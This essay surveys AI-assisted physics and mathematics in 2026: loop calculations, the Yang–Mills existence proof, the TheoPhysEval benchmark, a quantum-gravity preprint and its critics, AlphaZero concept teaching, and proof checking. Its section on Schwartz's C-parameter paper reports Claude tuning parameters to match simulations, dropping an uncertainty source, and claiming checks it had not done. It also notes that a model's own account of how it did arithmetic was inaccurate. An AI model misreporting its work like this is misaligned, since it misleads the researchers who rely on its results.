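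Lupsasca had joined OpenAI because of an earlier test. In 2025 he published a calculation of new symmetries of black holes that he thought only a handful of people could have done. A ChatGPT model reproduced it in less than 30 minutes, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). On another problem, the model made a typo in its answer but found the hard step in 11 minutes, using an identity from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s.

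### Claude as a graduate student

Schwartz, who had argued in 2022 that people should not expect to understand what machines understand, tested how much physics a model could do under supervision. As he recounts in *Vibe physics* (2026), he chose the sort of problem he would give a second-year graduate student, with established methods and an answer he was confident he could work out himself. He worked only by giving Claude Opus 4.5 written instructions and never edited a file himself.

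When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists sum up its shape with a number called the C-parameter:

C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

The three λs add up to 1 and measure how the momentum spreads in three perpendicular directions. If all the particles fly out along one line, C = 0, and if they spray out equally in all directions, C = 1. A spray of only three particles is flat, so λ₃ = 0 and C can't exceed 3/4. At that value the standard approximation breaks down because corrections that should be small become huge.

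The usual remedy is to add up all the largest corrections at once, even though there are infinitely many of them. The series 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + … shows why this can work. At x = 10, some of its terms exceed 2,700 in size, so adding only the first few gives a useless estimate, but the whole series adds up to e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005.

Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then had Claude follow a plan of 102 tasks that it had drawn up with help from GPT and Gemini. After three days Claude had finished 65 of them and written a 20-page draft that looked professional.

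Much of the draft was wrong. Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots agree with simulations. When asked for a band showing the result's uncertainty, it left out one source because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. It claimed to have verified formulas it had not checked. The worst mistake was in the formula underlying the whole paper, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm this was the problem. He then told Claude in two sentences what to rederive, and it did so correctly.

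GPT and Gemini caught some of Claude's mistakes, and GPT solved the hardest integral, but sometimes all three missed the same terms. After about two weeks and 110 drafts, Schwartz had a paper that would normally have taken a year. It contains a new theorem about how the calculation splits into simpler parts, and it makes predictions that experimenters can compare with collider data.

The episode is good evidence that a model in early 2026 could do original calculations if an expert checked every step. It is also evidence that such a model could fool people who did not know the answer, and perhaps itself. Later models are far more capable, so Claude Opus 4.5's error rate is a poor guide to theirs.

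### Nine loops, and theories on firmer ground

Von Hippel had publicly challenged AI companies to solve one of the big unsolved problems in his old field using only as much computing power as an ordinary academic could afford. One of his suggestions was a nine-loop amplitude, which is the ninth correction to the tree-level result, as each loop is one level of correction.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, describes on his blog Not Even Wrong how Anthropic took up the challenge in late summer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude which of the problems it was most likely to solve. They then asked it to calculate the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in planar N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a more symmetric relative of the theory of the strong force. After that they mostly told it to keep going. The computing cost between $1,000 and $2,000. On September 1 they sent the answer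 to Lance Dixon, an expert on these amplitudes who had ways to check it.

Claude apparently used only known methods. No particles in nature obey this theory, and nobody needs the nine-loop amplitude for a practical purpose. Arkani-Hamed hopes that such calculations will inspire a new geometric definition of the theory, and Woit does not know whether this one will help. But the work needed very little supervision, whereas only half a year earlier Schwartz had checked every line.

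In October, OpenAI's models proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no matter in it, exists mathematically. All the forces except gravity follow a type of theory that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954. Physicists were content with it, as 4gravitons explains, but mathematicians wanted a proof that it exists. A physicist can define such a theory on a grid of points and make the spacing smaller and smaller. The models proved that, for the pure theory, the results settle down to something consistent as the spacing goes to zero. They put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

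OpenAI also described one of its constructions as a "unified completion of the Standard Model". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, on Not Even Wrong, Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass in the Standard Model, and does not explain how its single force would split into the forces physicists observe. He also denies that the proof about pure Yang–Mills theory settles half of the related Millennium Prize problem. His point about the Higgs field is hard to answer, because a correct theorem can be about a theory that does not describe nature.

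Woit was much kinder to a preprint by Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist spending a year at OpenAI. Physicists have put electromagnetism and the strong force on a grid for about fifty years. The weak force is harder because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and grids tend to spoil that difference. Martin Lüscher solved a simple version of the problem in 1998. According to Not Even Wrong's *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Craig proposed a way to extend Lüscher's method to cases that include the Standard Model, and GPT-6 Astra led the proof after several rounds with him and outside experts. Craig and his colleagues suggested tests, which Astra carried out, some of them in Lean. As far as Woit knows, Craig had never published on the subject, so the model seems to have supplied some of the expertise he lacked.

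### The sign of a coefficient

In November, Anthropic's researchers announced a result about black holes in anti-de Sitter space, an imaginary universe with a negative cosmological constant. Hawking and Don Page found in 1983 that in such a universe, a hot gas of particles turns into a black hole above a certain temperature. According to a widely used conjecture, this universe is equivalent to a gravity-free quantum theory on its boundary, in which the same change looks like quarks and gluons breaking free of one another.

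Physicists knew that the change is abrupt when the particles of the boundary theory interact strongly. Since 2003 they had wanted to know whether it is also abrupt when they interact weakly. The answer depends on a quantity u, which is zero when the particles are confined, and on an expression that takes roughly this form for small u:

S = au² + bu⁴

The system settles at the value of u that makes S smallest. As the temperature rises, a falls from positive to negative. If b is positive, the lowest point stays at u = 0 until a reaches zero, then moves away smoothly. If b is negative, S rises from u = 0 to a hump at u² = a/(2|b|) and then falls. A point beyond the hump can become the lowest while a is still positive, and the system then jumps there.

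So whether the change is abrupt depended on the sign of b, which appears only in a three-loop calculation. An internal Claude model found b = −1.481 × 10⁻³ λ², where λ measures the strength of the interaction. Because b is negative, the change is abrupt. In the theory with gravity, the valley at u = 0 corresponds to a gas of particles, the hump to a small unstable black hole, and the far side to a large stable black hole.

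A physicist set the task. *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026) describes how one copy of the model coordinated several others that worked on separate parts. The copies compared independent programs and methods and reproduced known results, and the physicist checked special cases. One group of coefficients came from a single method, but an error there should not change the sign. The calculation does not establish that the change stays abrupt at every strength between weak and strong. It also does not describe our universe, whose cosmological constant, if it has one, is positive.

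### Fifty unpublished problems

Individual successes are hard to weigh because companies can choose which ones to publish. Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore helped to build a fairer test after giving a leading model a problem whose answer he had worked out but never published. The model failed but did better than he expected, and he and a colleague then collected 50 such problems from physicists. Some contributors gave up the chance to publish a result elsewhere, and others did a little research just for the test.

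In the test described in *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a program marks only the final answers. The models may use the tools a physicist would use, including the web in some runs. In September the best models solved about 60 percent of the problems. GPT-6 Astra's score of nearly 90 percent, reported earlier, was provisional. When Raju's team gave the model the human answers to compare with its own, it found subtle errors in the human ones. After reviewing these errors, the team raised the model's score to 49 out of 50, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). A correct answer cost less than three dollars on average and took one instruction. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92 percent.

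Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of the faulty answers. He now uses GPT-6 Astra to check one of his old papers each day, and it returns comments on nearly all of them.

This is the best evidence that a machine can do the daily work of a theoretical physicist, since the answers were not online and the contributors had tried to make the problems hard. However, marking only the final answer leaves out the reasoning. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) marked derivations step by step, with more mixed results. Five models fully reproduced between 49 and 68 percent of 63 published derivations. Without tools, they scored between 19 and 74 percent on 43 problems about what would follow if a condition of a known theory were changed. Tools helped four of the five finish more of these problems, but conceptual mistakes and missing steps remained.

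### A quantum theory of empty space

On November 25, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford University who also works for OpenAI, released a preprint that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. He credits GPT-6 Astra, which he worked with for months, using about 400 million tokens. OpenAI supplied the computing power.

Physicists usually treat gravity as a quantum force by describing small ripples on a fixed space-time, but at high energies the calculations give infinite answers. This approach is also hard to reconcile with general relativity, in which no part of space-time is fixed. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, tries to quantize gravity without a fixed background.

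He starts with two events, one after the other. Light spreading out from the first event traces a cone through space-time, and light converging on the second traces another. The region between the cones is called a causal diamond, and everything in it can receive a signal from the first event and send one to the second. This region can stretch and bend, so he locates points relative to its boundary and uses the light rays there as a clock.

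Einstein's equations include constraints, which restrict what the gravitational field can be at the start as well as how it changes. Chandrasekaran solves these on the cones first. He then turns what is left into a quantum theory by a standard recipe. In classical physics, a position x and its momentum p are numbers, so xp = px. In quantum physics they obey

xp − px = iħ

and he imposes rules of this kind on the gravitational field at the boundary. To describe a larger region, he joins diamonds together and adds up all the possible states on the boundaries they share.

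He reports several results. One is a finite amplitude for two gravitons appearing and disappearing, where the usual method gives infinity. A simple integral illustrates how this can happen, with G as the strength of gravity and k as the energy of a ripple:

∫ dk / [k(1 + Gk)] = ln(1 + 1/G)

with k running from 1 to infinity. For G = 0.01 this is about 4.6. But someone who first expands the expression in powers of G has to begin with the integral of 1/k, which is infinite. The infinity comes from the expansion and is absent from the original integral. Chandrasekaran argues that something similar is true of gravity.

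He also argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states. From this he obtains the entropy of a black hole, which Jacob Bekenstein and Hawking had found to be a quarter of the area of its horizon in Planck units. He also gets a small correction that agrees with one Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. He then derives Einstein's equations, with their first quantum corrections, as the low-energy limit of his theory.

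The theory covers only empty space. It has gravitons and black holes but no electrons, quarks or light, so even if it is right, it is not a theory of everything. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that the theory currently offers nothing to measure, and that, according to a footnote, one step in the argument about the diamond's states is heuristic, meaning plausible but unproved.

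### The objections

Oppenheim, whose rival theory keeps gravity classical, replied the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but writes that the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity".

He distrusts the recipe itself because many quantum theories can have the same classical limit. The order of multiplication matters in quantum theory but not in classical theory, so the classical expression x²p², for instance, could become xp²x or the average of x²p² and p²x², which differ by ħ². General relativity doesn't determine which to choose. Oppenheim thinks Chandrasekaran's solution of the constraints on the cones is sound. But other ways of solving them probably lead to different quantum theories, and solving them before quantizing may give a different answer from quantizing first.

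He also proposes three tests for any candidate. It should derive a black hole's entropy by counting its microscopic states, have the symmetry of general relativity, under which no coordinate system is special, and reduce to general relativity in the classical limit. In his view, Chandrasekaran's theory has not passed any of them. He says the entropy comes from an older mathematical argument rather than a count of states, and that the proof that a diamond has finitely many states assumes its conclusion. He also says that the symmetry is an axiom nobody has shown that any theory satisfies, and that the classical limit relies on an energy operator Chandrasekaran never constructs.

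The preprint contains an answer of sorts to the objection about symmetry. Chandrasekaran defines his quantities relative to the boundary so that they do not depend on coordinates, and he argues in an appendix that general relativity, in the form he uses, satisfies his axioms. Oppenheim evidently finds this unconvincing. The objection about the finite number of states looks more serious, because the entropy depends on that number and Chandrasekaran himself calls a step in the same part of the argument heuristic.

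Oppenheim also had a team of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against them. The agents listed 21 and judged that the paper overcame one minor obstacle, avoided seven, got past six by assumption and did not mention the other seven. Oppenheim says he has not checked all the details. The count is only a rough guide, because a theory can legitimately avoid some problems by changing the method, and the agents had to decide what counted as avoiding a problem.

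Woit was harsher and less specific. Asked about the preprint in the comments on his blog, he called it "worthless slop". He said he had seen thousands of papers make similar claims about quantum gravity that had not worked out, and that this one came from a company with a record of misleading claims about physics. A reader objected that it was clearly written. Woit's experience is a reason to expect the theory to fail, but it doesn't help anyone find where it fails. His comparison with mathematics was stronger. If a computer has checked the proof of an important new theorem, readers know that a long paper contains something worthwhile, but they have no such guarantee for a theory of physics.

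Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist at Chicago State University, found that the preprint overlaps with earlier ideas and makes no testable prediction, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. In related work in July, Ciambelli and Klinger (2026), in *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces*, had already built a quantum theory from data on two intersecting surfaces of light rays. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more favorable. He thought the preprint made some progress without solving quantum gravity, and that it contained work that would once have taken years. According to 张 (2026), in *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议*, he doubted that a similar paper would have attracted so much attention before AI.

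Chandrasekaran has not said which calculations and proofs were Astra's. At an OpenAI event in October, he said while discussing a different project that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the results matter, while the agents calculate, try other approaches and review arguments. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he stressed that human judgment is essential for results that formal tools cannot check. If he worked the same way on gravity, the basic idea was probably his.

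### Deriving, proposing and confirming

In 2026, AI contributed to physics mostly by deriving consequences of theories that people had already written down. Examples include the results on gluons and gravitons, the C-parameter, the nine loops and the coefficient b. The best models are at least as good at such derivations as most physicists, and much faster and cheaper. If the missing laws were already implied by something on paper, and the only obstacle were the length of the calculation, there would be good reason to expect machines to find them soon.

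Proposing a law takes more than calculation, though calculation is a large part of it. Someone who changes a basic assumption has to work out what the new theory implies before judging it, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models are fairly good at this too. Chandrasekaran's preprint is the most ambitious proposal so far, but it starts from Einstein's theory and a recipe that physicists have used since the 1920s, and adds no new principle like the ones that led Einstein to general relativity. It would also be a poor candidate for the test that Deutsch accepted, which SlashGear and others describe, because a person seems to have chosen the problem.

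In an earlier attempt, the physicist Steve Hsu published a 2025 paper in Physics Letters B on whether quantum mechanics could be modified, based on an original idea from GPT-5. The journal's reviewers accepted it, but Oppenheim examined it and found that the idea was wrong, as Not Even Wrong's *Theoretical Physics Slop* recounts. If models can produce plausible theories faster than physicists can find the flaws in them, having more proposals will not necessarily speed up progress.

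Choosing a good question may be the hardest part to automate. Raju does not plan another set of problems. He says the contributors have already supplied the hardest ones they could, and that well-defined calculations people can do have reached their limit as a test. Physicists can still give the models open questions, but there are no known answers to grade against. Giving models questions also does not test whether they can decide which ones deserve years of work. There is little evidence from 2026 about that skill, because people set nearly all the problems. Claude did choose the nine-loop amplitude, but from von Hippel's suggestions, and Anthropic had asked which problem it could probably solve rather than which mattered most.

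No AI system has yet proposed a fundamental law that an experiment has confirmed. Schwartz's calculation makes testable predictions, but they follow from the accepted theory of the strong force, so a success would confirm that theory and his approximation. Farmer, writing in Science 2.0 a few days before the quantum gravity preprint appeared, distinguished between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. Chandrasekaran's black-hole entropy is at best an explanation of a known result, and arguably not even that, because nobody has ever measured the entropy of a black hole. His result matches other theorists' calculations, but any good theory of quantum gravity would probably have to match them, and several rival theories also do. Confirming a prediction would require an experiment that can distinguish between these theories, and physicists do not have one.

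## Whether people can follow what a machine has found

Physicists might be unable to understand a law proposed by a machine, even if an experiment confirmed it. No machine has found such a law yet, so the best evidence comes from chess players who tried to learn from a program and from mathematicians who have to make sense of proofs that no person wrote.

### Teaching as a test of understanding

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics. It would transform science, but they think scientists would not be satisfied without knowing how it reached its predictions.

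They borrow a test of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, which says that scientists understand something if they have a theory of it and can recognize the theory's characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a swarm of bouncing molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The test makes imaginative understanding easier to measure, and people can meet it to different degrees.

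Machines have already helped scientists pass it. Chemists used computers to look for the structure of ammonia, NH₃, under high pressure. Instead of densely packed molecules, they found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They realized that one molecule was giving a proton to another,

2NH₃ → NH₂⁻ + NH₄⁺,

as happens in ordinary acid-base chemistry. Chemists can now apply this idea to matter under high pressure without running a simulation. AlphaFold had not given biologists an idea of this kind, so Krenn and colleagues counted it as an oracle.

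They also proposed that a machine understands a theory if it can teach the theory to a human expert. A machine whose pupils fail may still understand the theory, as Schwartz's remark about teaching calculus to a cat suggests. Successful teaching doesn't prove understanding either. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) raises the possibility that a machine could bring people understanding without having any. Textbooks already do this, but a textbook contains answers only to questions its author foresaw, so teaching is better evidence of understanding if the pupil can ask questions.

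Krenn has since become more worried about whether people can follow what machines find. The science journalist Grace Huckins quotes him in her book on AI and science, *The Prediction Revolution* (2026). According to 72news.ru, which summarizes an excerpt from MIT Technology Review, he expects computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this completely unacceptable, because he sees the whole purpose of physics as understanding things from first principles. He hopes other tools, perhaps including neural networks, will break such solutions into pieces people can manage.

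Small pieces would let physicists check a solution, but they might not be enough for understanding, as Deutsch found with Grover's algorithm.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity, so a machine can arrive at some of our concepts by itself. Been Kim of Google DeepMind wanted to know whether people could also learn AlphaZero's concepts that they did not already have. She had shown in 2018 that popular methods for explaining neural networks did not really explain them, and had decided to teach people part of what a network had learned rather than describe all of it.

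Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a team that included Kim, first had to find the concepts. AlphaZero's network turns every chess position into a long list of numbers, z. To choose a move, the program explores many possible continuations and picks the most promising. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, v, consisting mostly of zeros, such that

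v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ comes from the continuation AlphaZero chose and z⁻ from a worse one, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose the lists had only three entries, and that the chosen continuation gave (5, 2, 7) and then (6, 1, 4), while the rejected one gave (3, 2, 9) and then (2, 3, 4). The weights (1, 0, 0) pass, because 5 > 3 and 6 > 2. The weights (0, 0, 1) fail at the first step, because 7 < 9. So the first entry may track something that AlphaZero was trying to increase. Schut and colleagues treated each such v as a concept. In some cases they reversed the inequality, to find things AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

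The positions came from cases where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would score about 61 percent against the weaker one, so AlphaZero had learned these concepts late.

Next they tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could improve it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

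The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in games between human experts. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always worked better, which removed 27.1 percent of those remaining. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have survived both stages. People rarely use a concept that is missing from human games, though some may know it.

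The human students were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
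|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, including this one. After studying AlphaZero's continuations, he solved two of four new ones.

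This evidence is encouraging but rather weak. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and mention that the puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. To rule that out, they would have needed a second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, similar to the comparison they ran with the student network. They also admit that it is unclear what the puzzles for a concept have in common. The grandmasters seem to have acquired a skill that neither they nor their teachers could put into words. Physicists have the opposite problem with quantum mechanics, because they can write down the rules but lack a feeling for them.

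### From chess to physics

Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that a weaker network could learn, so their results show that people can learn some of what a machine has found, but not how much. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason to think that much of it may be foreign to us. They studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers that make it play so well. However, the deeper layers may hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

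A grandmaster can also trust AlphaZero because it wins, but physicists would have no such record of success for a machine that proposed a theory of quantum gravity. Kim acknowledges that a scientist would hardly be satisfied with solving problems by a method she could not explain to her colleagues.

But physics may be easier in one way, because a fundamental law might be a short equation that a machine could print. Grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero only through examples, because good chess depends on weighing many features of a position at once. Physicists would still have to learn what the equation implied, and they could use worked examples for this, as the grandmasters did.

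### Explanations that make people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that a correct explanation can do harm. A program worked out rules for winning a disguised version of tic-tac-toe, in which players claimed cells on islands and won with three cells on one island or three of the same resource. People then studied explanations of the rules in words and pictures.

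Ai and colleagues predicted that the explanations would help only inside a "cognitive window", where the rules are not too complicated to state and a person does not have to keep too much in mind to apply them. Explanations inside the window led people to do significantly better than those who learned the game by themselves, while explanations outside it led people to do significantly worse.

The same strategy can fall inside or outside the window depending on how it is expressed. One rule for winning within two turns is to make a move after which your opponent can neither win at once nor stop you from winning on your next turn. To use it, you have to imagine every possible reply. Another rule is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, where a pair is two of one player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty. This works because your opponent can normally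 block only one pair, and you can see at a glance whether a move qualifies.

The players studied these rules only briefly, whereas a physicist spends years learning to handle complicated theories, so her window is probably much wider. But the experiment suggests that Krenn's tools would have to both cut a solution into pieces and find shortcuts like counting pairs. Nobody knows whether every law has such shortcuts.

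### Certainty without insight

Mathematicians have more experience than physicists with results that people can trust but not understand, because a computer can check a proof completely. A proof checker such as Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which applies a fixed list of rules. The kernel accepts a line of a proof only if a rule permits it, regardless of why the step was taken. For example, one rule permits B if earlier lines establish A and "A implies B". If no rule permits a line, the kernel rejects the proof.

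In December 2026 Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about linear operators, which turn vectors into other vectors. An operator leaves a subspace invariant if it never moves a vector out of it. A rotation of ordinary space, for instance, leaves its axis invariant. In an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space physicists use for quantum states, a vector can be an endless list of numbers. The operator

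(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …)

has no axis, but it does leave invariant the subspace of all lists that begin with 0. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor leaves a closed subspace invariant, apart from the zero vector alone and the whole space.

Claude proved that the answer is no by building an operator with no such subspace. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) explains that the construction starts with finite-dimensional spaces of increasing size. It uses nilpotent operators, which turn every vector into zero when applied enough times. For example, (x₁, x₂, x₃) → (0, x₁, x₂) turns any list of three numbers into zeros after three applications. Small changes then make it possible to move from these operators to a single operator on infinite lists.

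The paper is only five pages long, as Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) notes. A specialist can read it and perhaps reuse its ideas. Anthropic's researchers read it and improved the presentation. The formal version is written for computers. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that it passed three independent checkers and depends on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had known for decades of such operators on some more general spaces, called Banach spaces, so a slip in the statement could have turned a major discovery into an old result. The checkers would not have caught the slip, because they test only whether the proof establishes the statement they are given.

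Some theorems have no known proof short enough for a person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a search program to prove one about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². One can color the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one color, but this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. A computer checked it, so mathematicians know that the coloring fails at 7,825, but the proof gives no simple reason why.

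A short result can be just as unenlightening. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps made of polynomials, such as

(x, y) → (x + y², y).

The polynomial map (x, y) → (x + y², y) never flattens the plane around any point, and another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v), undoes it. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map can always be undone by another if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that Alpöge's counterexample fitted into a single post on X. It disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional case open. Anyone who can differentiate polynomials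 can check it. But according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that it "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are a great many polynomials and that machines are better at searching through them.

Proof checkers could help physicists in the same limited way. For example, once somebody had written out Chandrasekaran's argument for a finite number of quantum states in full, a proof checker could show whether it is valid, but not whether space-time obeys his axioms.

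### Translating a machine's internal activity

If a machine cannot explain a discovery well, researchers might find the explanation by studying the machine. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how their early hopes faded. In 2023 they began matching combinations of neurons to concepts, but different teams got different results for the same network. A combination that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to text unrelated to religion.

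In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire was much more optimistic. From preliminary checks of one language model, he estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. TheZvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but does not think it means researchers will soon solve interpretability. Even a perfect list of the neurons' jobs would be like a dictionary, and someone who had looked up every word in Newton's *Principia* would still have to follow the argument.

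Researchers may never get a complete account of a large network. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that much of what goes on in neural networks may be effectively impossible to observe. But physicists would not need a complete account. A translation into ordinary text of the internal activity that led a model to a particular discovery could be enough.

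Such a translation could be valuable because a model's own account of its thinking may be wrong. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. A model that discovered a theory of quantum gravity might give an equally conventional and inaccurate story of how it had done so, which would be a problem for the test that Deutsch accepted.

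But translation into text is likely to work worst for truly new concepts, where physicists need it most. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble concepts people already have, and that a new concept may need a new word. Physicists have invented many such words, including "entropy" and "spin". They learned what the words meant from equations and examples, and would probably have to learn a machine's new concepts the same way.

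Physicists might prefer a translation into equations. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025), Miles Cranmer notes that a new physical theory has to agree with all earlier observations, whereas a network starts from scratch each time someone trains it. He wants to use symbolic rules to build accumulated knowledge into networks. A law in symbols would also be easier to compare with the laws physicists already have.

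### What people keep when intuition fails

If a machine gave physicists a law that none of them understood intuitively, they could still write it down, provided it was short enough. They could also test it, since comparing a predicted number with a measured one doesn't require intuition, and engineers could use it to design things. People would then have representational access to the law, but they might need the machine's help to have it. If nobody could work out the law's consequences without a computer, a physicist without one could do little more than write the law down.

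Keeping the ability to argue about the law would be harder. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) defines collective human understanding as a community's shared ability to explain, predict and contest claims about how the world works, which its members pass on to newcomers. Machines could do the predicting, but to contest a claim, someone has to suspect that it is wrong, which often takes the feeling for consequences that de Regt and Dieks describe. Schwartz could find the worst mistake in Claude's draft because he knew the physics so well. If nobody had a feeling for a law, physicists would have to rely on other machines to find such mistakes.

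They might develop this feeling in time. The grandmasters improved after studying only 12 to 16 examples, and physicists could spend whole careers working with a new law.

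## Whether the deciding evidence can be obtained

Physicists will want evidence that a new law is true before they devote their careers to it. Some writers think a lack of evidence holds back fundamental physics more than a lack of intelligence does.

### Planes and pilots

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that intelligence is only one of the things science needs, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He expects very capable AI to speed up biology enormously, but gives particle physics as an example of a field that is short of data. Physicists have invented many theories but cannot choose between them because accelerators provide so little relevant data. He doubts that physicists would do "drastically better if they were superintelligent", except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

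Amodei expects limits of this kind to ease over time, because AI can help build the instruments that collect new data. His argument therefore implies a delay, whose length depends on what the instruments would have to do.

In the Science 2.0 article of November 2026, Hontas Farmer sees no fundamental reason why an AI could not run experiments one day, but people or robots would still have to build the apparatus. Farmer would sort tests of a theory by what they need, such as a laboratory bench, a telescope or an accelerator that somebody might foreseeably build, with a final category for tests that are possible only in principle. If testing a theory's one distinctive prediction required an accelerator as big around as the Earth's orbit, Farmer would not call the theory testable.

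### A ring 2,500 light-years around

Even that accelerator would be much too small to reach the Planck scale. The Planck energy is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, and the Large Hadron Collider reaches 1.36 × 10⁴ GeV. The ratio is

(1.2 × 10¹⁹) / (1.36 × 10⁴) ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴,

or about 10¹⁵. The collider's magnets bend protons around a ring 27 kilometers long. With magnets of the same strength, the energy of the protons is proportional to the length of the ring, so a ring that reached the Planck energy would be about 2,500 light-years around. A ring the size of the Earth's orbit would fall short by a factor of about 25 million. Both figures ignore the energy that protons radiate as they circle, which would make such machines even less practical.

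CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, hopes to replace it in the 2040s, according to Swissinfo's *At CERN, AI will drive future discoveries*. The most powerful replacement physicists have planned would collide protons at roughly 10⁵ GeV, which would narrow the gap of fifteen powers of ten by less than one.

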